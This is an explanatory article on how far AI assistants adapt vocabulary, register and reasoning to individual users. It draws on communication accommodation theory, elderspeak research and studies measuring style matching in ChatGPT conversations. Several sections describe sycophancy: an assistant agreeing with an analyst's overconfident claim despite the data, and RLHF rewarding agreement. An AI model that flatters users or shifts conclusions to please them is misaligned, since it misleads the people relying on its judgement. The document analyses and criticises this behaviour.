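# How far an AI assistant should adapt its register and reasoning style to each user

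## What an assistant can adapt to a user

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. One model may serve millions of people, and its replies to them differ in style and level of explanation as well as subject. A message full of slang tends to get a more casual answer than a formal letter would, and a physicist and a ten-year-old who ask about tides get different explanations. Linguists call this accommodation, which means changing how one communicates to suit the other person or, sometimes, to mark distance from them. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing.

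Adapting to the reader is useful because an explanation they cannot follow is worth little. But an assistant can also go too far and change the substance of its reply, so that someone who wanted a second opinion gets their own opinion back, reworded. How far an assistant should adapt therefore depends largely on which parts of a reply may change with the reader and which should stay the same.

An assistant can change five layers of a reply. Vocabulary is the choice of words, such as "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction". Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or technical, and it shows in greetings, contractions and jokes as well as in single words. Depth of explanation is how much the assistant spells out. Reasoning style is how the assistant justifies its answer to the user, such as with a formula, an example, an analogy or a step-by-step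 argument. The fifth layer is the conclusion, including how confidently the assistant states it, because that confidence affects what the user does. "It's almost certainly harmless" and "it's probably harmless, but get it looked at" express similar conclusions, but a user is more likely to get checked after reading the second.

### One question from two people

Suppose an online shop tests a new checkout page. Six of the 40 visitors who saw the old page bought something, compared with 11 of another 40 who saw the new one. Two people bring these numbers to an assistant.

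One user runs a shop by himself and is nervous about asking: "hi, sorry if this is a silly question!! 11 out of 40 people bought on my new checkout page, it was 6 out of 40 on the old one. i think the new one's better?? but i'm rubbish at maths. should i switch?" Another is an analyst who has made up her mind: "Checkout test, n = 40 per arm. Conversion 15% on A, 27.5% on B. B is the clear winner and I'm recommending rollout today. Please confirm."

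A good reply to the shopkeeper might be: "That's not silly at all, and the new page may well be better, but you can't tell from these numbers yet. Your 17 buyers are like 17 coin tosses, and even a fair coin gives a split as uneven as 11 to 6 about one time in three. I'd keep both pages going until at least 165 people have seen each one, then look again."

The assistant could tell the analyst, "I'd hold off. B may well be better, but the difference is 12.5 points with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +30, so B could also be slightly worse. I'd keep the test running until you have at least 165 per arm, which you need for 80% power at the observed effect."

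The two answers differ in four layers, and each difference helps one of the users. The shopkeeper would have had to look up "95% interval" and "power", and the analyst would have found the coin explanation slow. The few words of reassurance take nothing away from the answer and respond to something the shopkeeper wrote. The coin comparison is cruder than the interval because it ignores the 63 visitors who left without buying, but it leads to the same conclusion and he can check it by tossing a coin. Both users get the same verdict, degree of doubt and next step.

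If the assistant instead told the analyst "Agreed, B is the clear winner" and left the shopkeeper's reply as it was, only her certainty could explain the different verdict, because the data are identical. The same fault is harder to see when the assistant tells both of them to wait, but tells him that the result is "probably just luck" and her that it is "just short of conclusive". Either phrase might be acceptable on its own, but by using both, the assistant has interpreted the same numbers in two different ways. Adapting the level of detail can also do harm. If the reply had left out the figure of 165 to spare the shopkeeper some arithmetic, he would know that he should wait but not for how long.

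Sometimes the conclusion *should* differ. If the analyst adds that an earlier test on 2,000 visitors came out the same way, the verdict should shift because she has supplied evidence. If the shopkeeper mentions that he can switch back with one click, the advice may shift too, because what to do depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. The analyst's profession is a harder case. It makes it more likely that the visitors were split at random and that the counts are right, and a reply can reasonably rely on that, but it doesn't narrow the interval.

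OpenAI (2025) states in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases the question. In a companion example on fairness, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem for marking twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and both submissions should get a 5.

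### Where the evidence about a user comes from

A model's only information about the person typing is in its context window, the material it processes before it replies. Microsoft (2026) tells developers that everything in that window shapes the output, from attached files to the phrasing of the question.

The current message is the most direct evidence of the style a user wants. It may ask for a style outright, as when a user in one of OpenAI's examples asks how encryption works and wants only the gist, without the hard maths. The tone of the message can also guide the reply. The 2025 rules made a professional manner the default, but the assistant was supposed to answer a user who opened with "yooooooooo" with "Yo!"

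An assistant can also adapt to earlier turns of the conversation. For example, a user's question about what a term means suggests how deep the next answer should go. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) considers a less familiar case, in which earlier turns reveal which languages a person speaks and the model could choose or mix languages to match.

An assistant can also use a user profile, which is stored or supplied information about the user that the model reads before answering, including memory drawn from past conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) placed either summaries of earlier conversations or descriptions based on a survey into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message. This gives the model more to read but doesn't change the model itself. A developer can also change the model by retraining it on a user's data. A profile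 is useful when a request is ambiguous. Someone who asks for the Giants' roster could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, and a stored note that she follows the San Francisco team resolves the ambiguity.

Explicit settings are clearer evidence of what a user wants, because the user chose them. ChatGPT has five settings for how it talks, though Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, thinks most people have never opened them. A setting can still be wrong for some conversations, since someone who asked for blunt answers while working on spreadsheets may not want them on the evening after a funeral.

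Guesswork is the least reliable source of information about a user. The spelling "colour" suggests someone outside the United States, and grammar and slang can point to a region, a class or an ethnic group. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) covers varieties including British spelling, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, the English of Singapore. Researchers call the broader practice implicit personalisation, which *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes as a model deducing a user's background from nuances in the prompt and changing its reply to fit. This is awkward because the user never sees the guess and so cannot correct it. Even a correct guess can be irrelevant. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wearing traditional dress on video asks for dinner recipes. The faulty reply picks dishes to match her clothes, and the good one asks what she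 likes to eat.

OpenAI replaced that version of the rules in October 2026, announcing the new one in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has a section on context and memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises for German readers. Under the new rules, a model should not use information about the user merely because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of the same or higher standing. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Applied to the checkout test, this demanding standard means that an assistant whose profile of the analyst records her seniority and dislike of contradiction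 must still give her advice at least as good as it would give a stranger. These rules are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow them.

### Why a language model imitates

Much of the adaptation needs no user profile or instruction, because it follows from how a language model works. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end. These two steps repeat until the reply is finished. The model learns to assign these probabilities during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of mostly human writing. At each point in that writing, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise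 the probability of the token that actually came next.

People usually keep to one style within a piece of writing. A page that begins in legal English nearly always continues in legal English. Replies on a forum tend to share the slang and assumed knowledge of the post above them, partly because similar people write both. A model needs to learn these regularities to predict text well, so pretraining pushes it to continue in the style of whatever text it receives. Much of the text an assistant receives is the user's own, so it can match the user's style without any motive to please.

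There is no reason for the effect to be limited to style. An essay that opens by praising a plan more often develops the plan than argues against it, and a model that predicts text well will learn that pattern as well as the spelling.

A model straight out of pretraining makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers fix this in post-training, the stages that teach the model to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good replies to requests. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and the training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more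 likely. The grade may come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, or from a second model trained to predict human ratings. The version that relies on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to imitate the user. If all the example replies share one polite, even register, the model will drift towards it whoever is asking. Raters who enjoy hearing that they are right will score agreement highly, which pushes the model towards agreeing with users.

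### When agreement is sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces the word's use in AI research to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, who introduced sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF, because a model optimised for human approval need not be truthful or helpful. A sycophantic model, as commonly defined, adapts its output to please the user even when the result is flawed or incorrect. Sycophancy is better defined slightly more widely, as agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, which a reply can do without containing a false sentence.

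Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a reply is sycophantic. If the analyst had written that her test was inconclusive, the right reply would have been that she was correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a claim to expertise or a push against an earlier answer. Second, the reply shifts towards the cue. Third, the shift weakens what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by letting a bad premise through or dropping a needed caveat. "Agreed, B is the clear winner" meets all three. The kind opening of the shopkeeper's reply does not, because friendliness and a change of style do not count as a shift. A model that changes its answer after being told about the earlier 2,000 visitors has moved towards the user, but this is ordinary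 updating because the change doesn't weaken epistemic integrity.

Warmth and deference are separate, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) shows with an example. A user says he likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor, and asks whether the model likes it too. A warm reply that begins "I can understand why you like the poem" is sycophantic if it goes on to call the poem excellent, but not if it names the poem's flaws. A cold reply can also defer, by saying flatly "I like the poem", or disagree, by telling the user that he is wrong to like it.

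These two accounts do not cover exactly the same cases. Isley and colleagues ask whether the user's stated preference changes the model's judgement, which an experimenter can check by running the same request without the preference. A model that calls every poem excellent, whoever sends it and whatever they think of it, would show no difference in this check but would still be a flatterer. The test from Li and colleagues can catch this case because it counts groundless praise as a shift towards the user. However, it requires somebody to decide what an honest reply would have contained, which is easy for a sum but much harder for a poem.

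Sycophancy erodes epistemic independence, which means holding conclusions that change with evidence and not with who is asking or how hard they push. This independence applies to the model's judgement, not to the user's decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new rules that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The analyst may have good reasons to roll out the new page today whatever the numbers show. Once the assistant has told her plainly how little data from eighty visitors can prove, it can help her do it.

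## How and why people adjust their speech to each other

Much of the research on how people adapt their speech to their listeners belongs to communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues began developing in the early 1970s to explain why speakers shift accent or switch language around other people. Researchers later extended it to gesture, choice of topic and online writing, and a fiftieth-anniversary review, *Communication accommodation theory* (Giles, Edwards and Walther, 2023), added communication with machines as a new stage of the theory. The theory covers both why speakers adjust and how listeners perceive the adjustment. Listeners' perceptions explain why the same adjustment can please one person and insult another.

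### Towards the other person, or away

Convergence is making one's language more like the other person's. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) lists studies of convergence in behaviours ranging from speech rate to nodding. When John Dean, formerly President Nixon's lawyer, testified about the Watergate scandal, the formality of his vocabulary moved towards that of whichever senator was questioning him. A travel agent shifted her pronunciation from client to client according to their class and education.

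Speakers can also diverge. In a 1977 experiment that Giles and colleagues describe, Welsh adults learning Welsh sat in a language laboratory and answered survey questions from a man with a very English accent. Partway through, he asked why they were bothering with a "dying language with a dismal future". Their Welsh accents grew broader, some put Welsh words into their English answers, and one woman was silent for a while before gently conjugating a rude verb into the microphone.

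Keeping one's usual way of speaking is called maintenance, and listeners can interpret it as a deliberate choice. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) describes a study in which a woman asked bilingual pedestrians in Montreal for directions. When she asked in French, nearly half of the native English speakers answered in English.

When one variety of a language has more prestige than another, convergence can be upward or downward. A job applicant who adopts the interviewer's standard accent converges upward, and an interviewer who slips into the applicant's regional accent converges downward. Convergence can also be partial. Someone who talks at 100 words a minute might speed up to 150 for a partner who talks at 200.

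Speakers can converge with a listener in one way without converging in others. In 1970s Montreal, French Canadian shoppers sometimes used fluent English to ask an English-speaking shop assistant for a French-speaking one. They adopted the assistant's language without changing what they wanted. People can evidently adapt their manner while keeping the substance the same, as a good reply to the analyst with the checkout test had to do.

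### Approval, clarity and identity

People converge partly to be liked. They tend to like those who resemble them, and adjusting their speech is an easy way to become more like someone. In a 1975 study, speakers with a strong need for social approval matched their partner's loudness and pauses more closely than speakers with a weak need. People also tend to converge more towards those with more power. Salespeople in Taiwan converged to their customers more than the customers did to them, and foremen in a bilingual Quebec workplace converged more to managers than to workers. Giles and colleagues doubt that a wish for approval explains every such case. People who work in Thailand's tourist trade learn the visitors' languages because their income depends on it, whatever they think of the visitors.

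People also adjust their speech to be understood, and the best adjustment may involve no copying at all. *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* (Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles, 2025) separates approximation, which is moving towards or away from the other person's style, from interpretability, which is fitting one's speech to what the other person can follow. A speaker may even diverge to help, as when someone slows down so that a partner who talks too fast will slow down too, or a therapist says less so that a patient says more. The coin comparison for the nervous shopkeeper was an adjustment of this kind. Nothing in his message resembled it, so a score that counts only shared style would miss it.

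People also adjust their speech to show who they are. This is usually the motive for divergence, which depends heavily on the situation. In two Belgian experiments from 1979, a French-speaking Belgian talked with Flemish students in English, which both groups often used as a neutral language, and then asked a question that disparaged their language community. In the first experiment, students switched to Flemish only when the experimenter had stressed the two group memberships and they had known from the start that the man was hostile, and even then only half did. In the second, he asked the question in French, and nearly all of them switched.

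### Adjusting to a guess

Speakers can only adjust to their impression of the listener, which may be far from accurate. In a 1982 study, Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire paired people of unequal status who sounded alike at first. The lower-status speakers began to talk faster and with a more standard accent, while the higher-status speakers did the opposite. Their speech measurably diverged, but each believed they were converging because each was moving toward the way they expected someone of the other's status to talk.

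People sometimes adjust to how they expect someone to talk, which can differ from how that person actually talks. Chinese Thai children used more Chinese pronunciations with an interviewer who looked Chinese but spoke standard Thai. In New Zealand, women and men swore at similar rates among their own sex, but women swore more when men were present, presumably because they overestimated how much men swore. Native English speakers have also tried to talk the way they believe Singaporeans do and got it wrong.

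These speakers all meant well, but they relied on a category when they could have listened to the person. An assistant that responds to the spelling "colour" with a string of Britishisms would make the same mistake, and the mistake would be harder to excuse if the user had already written several paragraphs in a different style.

### What listeners make of it

How listeners respond to an adjustment depends on why they think the speaker made it. Simard, Taylor and Giles tested this in Canada in 1976 with an English Canadian who switched to French. French Canadian listeners responded more warmly when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced the switch. They also judged less harshly those speakers who did not adjust, if outside pressure seemed to be the cause.

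The same words in the same accent can therefore be a courtesy or an insult. Mocking mimicry may closely match the other person's speech, as *The "Dark Side" of CAT* (Giles, 2016) points out, and the closeness makes it offensive. A speaker may also converge to exploit someone, so a listener who suspects a sales pitch has reason to dislike an adjustment she would enjoy from a friend. When Castilian speakers in Catalonia tried to speak Catalan, Catalans replied in Castilian. The Catalans were converging by any linguistic measure, but they were also keeping outsiders from speaking Catalan with them.

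Listeners also misread speakers' motives. West Indian immigrants in one British city believed they were converging to the speech of their white neighbours, and on tape the two groups had become indistinguishable. But the neighbours were trying to lose that working-class dialect themselves, so they heard the immigrants as moving away from them.

Later research suggests that when listeners believe a speaker means badly, they like the speaker less and also judge the same behaviour to be less well adjusted to them. They give members of their own group more benefit of the doubt than they give outsiders. So a designer can't tell from a transcript alone what effect an adjustment had, because the effect depends partly on what the listener already believed about the speaker.

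### Elderspeak

Over-accommodation means adjusting further than the other person needs or wants. The best-studied case is elderspeak, the way many younger adults talk to older ones. It combines simple words and short sentences with slow, loud, sing-song delivery, and adds endearments such as "sweetie" and "we" in place of "you", as in "are we ready for our bath?" Researchers in the early 1980s estimated that such baby talk made up more than a fifth of what staff said to nursing home residents. Some nurses used it whatever the resident's abilities.

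Older people who could manage by themselves found this way of speaking demeaning and irritating, while those with much lower abilities found it nurturing and reacted well. Listeners are divided along similar lines about being called "dear". These differences make it hard to draw up a list of forbidden phrases.

In a 2009 study, Kristine Williams and colleagues filmed 80 episodes of care with 20 nursing-home residents who had dementia. They classified what the staff said as normal talk or elderspeak, and recorded whether the resident then cooperated or resisted, for instance by pulling away. The estimated probability of resistance was 0.55 after elderspeak (95% interval 0.44 to 0.66) and 0.26 after normal talk (0.12 to 0.44). The gap is large, but the sample is small and the type of talk wasn't randomly assigned, so the cause could run the other way. A nurse may well start to coax in a sing-song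 voice because she expects resistance. A later trial by Williams's group randomised 13 nursing homes and trained staff in some of them to avoid elderspeak. The trained staff used less of it, and residents' resistance fell further where elderspeak had fallen further, which makes it more likely that elderspeak itself causes some of the resistance.

Some features of elderspeak help listeners. In experiments in 1999, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden found that older people followed instructions better when the speaker spelled things out and used fewer subordinate clauses. Slowing down and raising the pitch, which mostly signalled that the speaker saw the listener as old, brought no such gain, and listeners reported more trouble communicating. This is limited evidence for a general rule, but it fits the difference between explaining more simply and speaking as if to a child.

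The damage may also build up. In a model that Ryan, Giles and colleagues proposed in 1986, a younger speaker assumes an older person is incompetent because of their age, and so speaks more simply. The older person then has fewer chances to show competence, may begin to doubt it, and may start to behave as the speaker expected. In the studies that Giles reviews, older people who asserted themselves against patronising talk seemed more competent but often less warm, while those who responded with a joke sometimes seemed both competent and warm. Those who let it pass came across as warm, but the speaker didn't learn that anything was wrong. A failed adjustment can therefore continue for years without complaint.

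### Matching without a motive

*Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, a 2004 paper by the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, explains matching without any of these motives. Hearing a word or sentence pattern makes it easier to retrieve for a while, an effect called priming, so the listener is more likely to use it when she next speaks. Pickering and Garrod argued that priming works on sounds, words, grammar and meaning, and that matching at one level encourages matching at the next, until both speakers have much the same mental picture of what they are discussing. The process is largely automatic, and speakers work out what the other person knows mainly when something has gone wrong.

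Grammar provides some of the best evidence that people copy each other's speech even when they aren't trying to be liked, because few people choose a sentence pattern for that reason. In experiments by Branigan, Pickering and Cleland in 2000, two people took turns describing pictures, one of them secretly following a script. The other person tended to reuse the pattern they had just heard, whether "the pirate gives the cake to the nun" or "the pirate gives the nun the cake", even when describing an unrelated picture. In 2008 Victor Ferreira and colleagues found the same effect in people with amnesia who were poor at recognising the sentences involved, and so were unlikely to be copying them as a social tactic.

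Priming by itself predicts that people match whatever they have just heard, more so if they have heard a lot of it, and regardless of the speaker's rank or charm. It doesn't explain why the Welsh learners moved away from the English accent they had been hearing, or why the children adapted to an interviewer's face. Accommodation theory explains both, but it does little to explain why a sentence pattern should carry over between strangers who gain nothing by it. Because the theory also allows for unconscious, automatic adjustment, a simple finding of convergence rarely decides between the two accounts.

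A 2011 experiment by Branigan and colleagues suggests that priming and people's motives and beliefs both play a part. People took turns naming pictured objects with an unseen partner, whose words came from a script. They adopted the partner's terms more often when they believed it was a computer than when they believed it was a person, and most often when they thought it was a basic, outdated computer. The partner's words were the same in each case, so people's beliefs about the partner affected how much they matched it. They were apparently trying to help a partner they thought had limited understanding. Most likely, priming steadily pulls people towards the other person's language, and motives and beliefs strengthen or override that pull.

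It is uncertain whether language models have social motives, so the predictions of the priming account carry over to them most easily. Those predictions depend only on recent input making similar output more likely, which is also true of a system that continues text in the style it receives. If the account holds for models, a model will match a user more closely as the user's share of the conversation grows, whoever the user is. The comparison is limited because priming in people weakens as memory fades, whereas a model can draw on its whole context window for every word it adds. People who share a picture of a situation can also disagree about it, so the human evidence on priming gives no reason to think that matched grammar leads to matched opinions.

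Of the social motives, approval has the closest counterpart in a model. Training on human ratings could make a model behave as though it wanted to be liked, whether or not it does. Identity applies poorly because a model has no threatened language community to defend, though it might reproduce the divergence in its training text. A model needs no motive to adjust to stereotypes, because a label such as "retired" or "professor" is more text in its context window, and human writing has many examples of people adjusting to labels. To distinguish this from imitating the user's style, one could send the shopkeeper's chatty message with a note that the writer is a professor of statistics. A formal, technical reply would mean the model was following the label rather than the message.

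The predictions about listeners apply regardless of what happens inside the assistant. A user who thinks an assistant is using slang as a trick to keep her subscribed will probably resent it, even if the assistant produced the slang only because it was likely to follow hers.

### How much is enough

Accommodation theory supports some practical advice, including that more matching is not always better. In a 1979 study by Giles and Smith, listeners found a speaker patronising when he converged on all three of pronunciation, speech rate and content, and they preferred convergence on rate and content alone. Giles and Smith concluded that people differ in how much convergence they tolerate and react badly to more than that. The studies of stereotyping and elderspeak also suggest that speakers should adjust to a person's own words before the group that person belongs to, and that help with understanding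 is safer than an imitated accent or a pet name.

Adjusting too little is also a fault, and perhaps a more common one. When college students described conversations in which someone had misjudged how to talk to them, 90% of the cases involved too little adjustment. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) reports that people rated social robots that adjusted too much above robots that adjusted too little.

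The theory doesn't specify how far a speaker should adjust, and its central principle can't be used to work that out. Giles and Gardikiotis state that well-calibrated accommodation brings rapport, satisfaction and mutual understanding, and that poorly calibrated accommodation does the reverse. But under the theory, the listener decides whether a speaker has adjusted too much, and Fowler and colleagues write that no communicative behaviour is inherently over- or under-accommodative. Together, these claims come close to the tautology that people like the adjustments they like. They can explain why an adjustment failed, but they give a speaker little guidance before talking to a stranger.

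Past studies also lack a common scale for measuring accommodation. Fowler and colleagues contrast a study that counted words, interruptions, pauses and laughs with one that asked grandchildren whether a grandparent had been respectful, affectionate and supportive, though both called the result accommodation. They propose a standard questionnaire, which they tested in three studies with 416, 398 and 356 people. It should make findings easier to compare, but it still records only how people perceive and judge an adjustment.

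A more serious gap for an assistant is that accommodation theory has no separate measure of whether a reply is true. Suppose the analyst with the checkout test had been told "Agreed, B is the clear winner". She would have understood the reply at once, felt that it suited her and enjoyed the exchange. Under the theory, all of that would count in the reply's favour, whether or not B was the clear winner.

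## Measuring how far language models match their users' style

Most researchers who study whether an assistant adapts its style count function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. These words reflect style more than topic, and writers seldom choose them deliberately, so similar rates of use suggest similar styles. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) uses a dictionary to count them by category. These counts haven't settled whether language models match their users' style. Two studies drew on the same archive of ChatGPT conversations, but one concluded that the model matches its users far more than people match each other, and the other that it matches them less.

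### Two formulas

Language style matching (LSM) compares how often two people use a category of word. If a and b are their rates, then

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose personal pronouns make up 10% of the words in the shopkeeper's message about his checkout page and 6% of the reply. The rates differ by 4 points and add up to 16, so the score is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Identical rates score 1, and a category that appears in only one of the two texts scores 0. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for eight or nine categories and take the average.

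Swapping the two rates leaves the score at 0.75, so LSM can't show whether the assistant adapted its style to the shopkeeper's or the reverse. Perhaps neither adapted, and both always write that way.

In 2011 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee used a directional score instead. It measures how much likelier a reply is to contain a feature when the message before it contained the same feature:

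Score = P(reply has the feature, given that the user's message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose 40 out of 100 messages to an assistant contain a negation, such as "not" or "never", and 24 of the replies to those 40 contain one too. The probability of a negation in a reply to a message that contains one is then 24/40, or 0.60. If 36 of all 100 replies contain a negation, the overall probability is 0.36, and the score is the difference, 0.24. A score of zero means that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score means that the assistant used negations less often than usual when the user had just used one.

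The directional score depends on the order of the messages. A researcher can repeat the calculation with the assistant's message first and the user's answer second, which gives the user a score too. The directional score therefore shows who follows whom, which language style matching (LSM) alone can't do, but it doesn't show why. For example, if a user asks why a program does not run, the answer will probably contain a "not" whatever its style.

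### Models in other people's conversations

One way to judge a model's score is to have the model write a line in a conversation between two people and compare it with what the person actually said. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, did this with everyday dialogues by learners of English (the DailyDialog collection), film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read at least five turns, wrote the next one, and continued as that speaker until the conversation ended. The sixteen models were eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version that had also gone through post-training. For comparison, the researchers scored the original human line and a line picked at random from elsewhere in the same collection.

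The models matched function words more closely than the random line did in 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection, so they were clearly responding to the conversation. Instruction tuning weakened the effect. In the everyday dialogues, the human lines had an average language style matching (LSM) score of 0.54 and the random lines 0.50. The largest Llama scored 0.57 before instruction tuning and 0.53 after it. The largest Gemma fell from 0.57 to 0.49, slightly below the random lines.

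Post-training seems to give a model a style of its own, which it uses with every user. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) is consistent with this, since it found that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writers in style than base models do.

Names were an exception. Blevins and colleagues also measured how many proper nouns a line shared with the line before it. In the everyday dialogues, the overlap was 1.5% for people and 2.0% for the largest pretrained Gemma, but 6.7% for the instruction-tuned version. The pattern was the same in the film scripts. In the radio interviews, instruction tuning again increased the overlap, though generally to no more than the human level. An assistant can evidently repeat a customer's name without adapting its style much to her.

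Some of the pretrained models' high scores come from words they left out. In one dialogue, a customer buying flowers says "I will take ten." The human florist asks whether she wants to add some baby's breath, and the largest pretrained Llama asks "Do you want them delivered?" The customer hadn't used a quantifier, a word such as "some" or "many", so the florist's "some" lowers his score, while Llama gets a perfect match on quantifiers because it didn't use one either. Blevins and colleagues suspect that such matches explain at least part of the pretrained models' lead over people.

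The set-up also differs somewhat from ordinary use of an assistant. The researchers cut every reply off at 40 tokens, and the models were continuing someone else's scene, with no user to help.

### One archive, opposite verdicts

Researchers have studied real use with WildChat, an archive of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) calculated the directional score for both users and ChatGPT in up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. She used nine categories of function word and, separately, 100 common nouns. For comparison, she scored people in DailyDialog and in an archive of technical support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. The English results are below. The column without negation shows the average of the other eight function-word categories.

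| Who is replying | Function words | Without negation | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.132 |
| People in Ubuntu support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.021–0.023 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as closely as they matched its own, and their nouns three times as closely. When a user had just used one of the nouns studied, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it too. In all eight languages, ChatGPT matched its users more closely than they matched it on both measures. Its average function-word score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian. Blevins concludes that the model "dramatically" overfits to its users' style.

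Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculated LSM over whole conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar archive that covers 25 models. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 0.68. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the averages ranged from 0.63 for an early Llama to 0.72 for Claude 2, though the Claude 2 average is based on only 59 conversations. According to LIWC's guidance, most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94.

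These results are compatible because a model can move toward a user's style and still be far from it. Suppose pronouns normally make up 4% of a model's words, but 5% when it responds to a user who writes with 10%. A directional measure would register the user's clear influence, but the model's LSM with that user would rise only from 0.57 to 0.67, because its usual style was so far from the user's to begin with.

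The two studies rank the categories in opposite orders. In English, ChatGPT's highest directional score was for negation, at 0.213, and its lowest was for prepositions, at 0.022. Durandard and colleagues found the best matching on prepositions and the worst on negation. Nearly all long texts contain prepositions at a fairly steady rate, so two long texts will match well whether or not one influenced the other. Negations are rarer, so small differences in rate lower LSM a lot, but a negation in the user's message makes one in the reply much more likely.

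Language models seem to match their users' content more than their style. ChatGPT picks up a user's nouns readily, but its function words shift only slightly and stay some distance from the user's. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference abstract on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, reports a similar split, with about 77% of the conversations converging in meaning and about 57% diverging in language.

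It is much less clear whether people would have matched these users any better. LSM scores depend heavily on text length. Blevins and colleagues got only 0.54 for human lines in everyday dialogues, where a turn averages 13 words. Negation scored highest of all the categories there because so many lines contain no negation. Durandard and colleagues themselves warn that absolute scores depend on context. Neither study had people answer the same requests at the same length, which a fair comparison would need.

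### Shared topic and long replies

The noun scores are high partly because ChatGPT answers the question, which often means reusing the user's nouns. Blevins required each English noun to have at least one synonym in a dictionary database, so that repeating it would be a choice. But her list includes "code", "function", "file" and "error", and it is hard to help someone whose function returns an error without using those words. An assistant that used synonyms instead would get a lower score and confuse its users.

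Topic also affects negation, a category of function words that carries a good deal of meaning. As the table shows, leaving it out lowers ChatGPT's average from 0.068 to 0.050 and raises the average for people in DailyDialog to 0.041. Those people followed each other more closely than ChatGPT followed its users on articles, conjunctions, prepositions and quantifiers. ChatGPT still scores about twice as high as the people in the Ubuntu chats. On this evidence, "dramatically" is fair for nouns but too strong for English function words.

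Length is also a problem, because the directional score records only whether a feature is present, and a long reply contains almost every feature. The English WildChat sample has roughly 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 30 in DailyDialog and 40 in the Ubuntu chats. If 98% of replies contain a preposition, the score for prepositions can't go above 0.02, however closely the model follows its user.

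Message length can also make one side look more accommodating than the other. Suppose that in 100 exchanges an assistant uses a category of word in 80 of its replies and the user in 40 of his messages. Both use it in 36 exchanges, compared with 32 expected by chance. The assistant's score is 36/40 − 80/100 = 0.10. If the counts are the same when the user answers the assistant, his score is 36/80 − 40/100 = 0.05. The link between their words is equally strong in both directions, but the assistant scores twice as high because it writes more. Blevins found a gap of about this size for function words, and her formula doesn't correct for length.

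A different method suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, each with at least five exchanges. They described each message by its rates of ten kinds of function word and measured its similarity to the message before it. They then subtracted its similarity to a message from the other side of a randomly chosen conversation. GPT-4o's replies were 0.068 more similar to their own user's messages than to a random user's. Users' messages were 0.037 more similar to the replies in their own conversation than to those in a random one. The first figure is the same as Blevins's, but the scales are unrelated. Each comparison involves one user message and one reply, in either order, so the greater length of the replies shouldn't favour either side.

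Shared topics could still favour the model. Some of the extra similarity comes from discussing the same thing, since a random conversation is usually about something else. The model's replies also have to address the user's message, whereas users are free to change the subject. When Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic, the users' figure was 0.055 for coding and for factual questions, 0.061 for creative writing, and only 0.018 for the large group that fitted none of their categories. They attribute the high figures to the task, which largely determines how both sides write. They don't give the same breakdown for the model, but its replies were tied to the same tasks.

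### Grammar with the topic held constant

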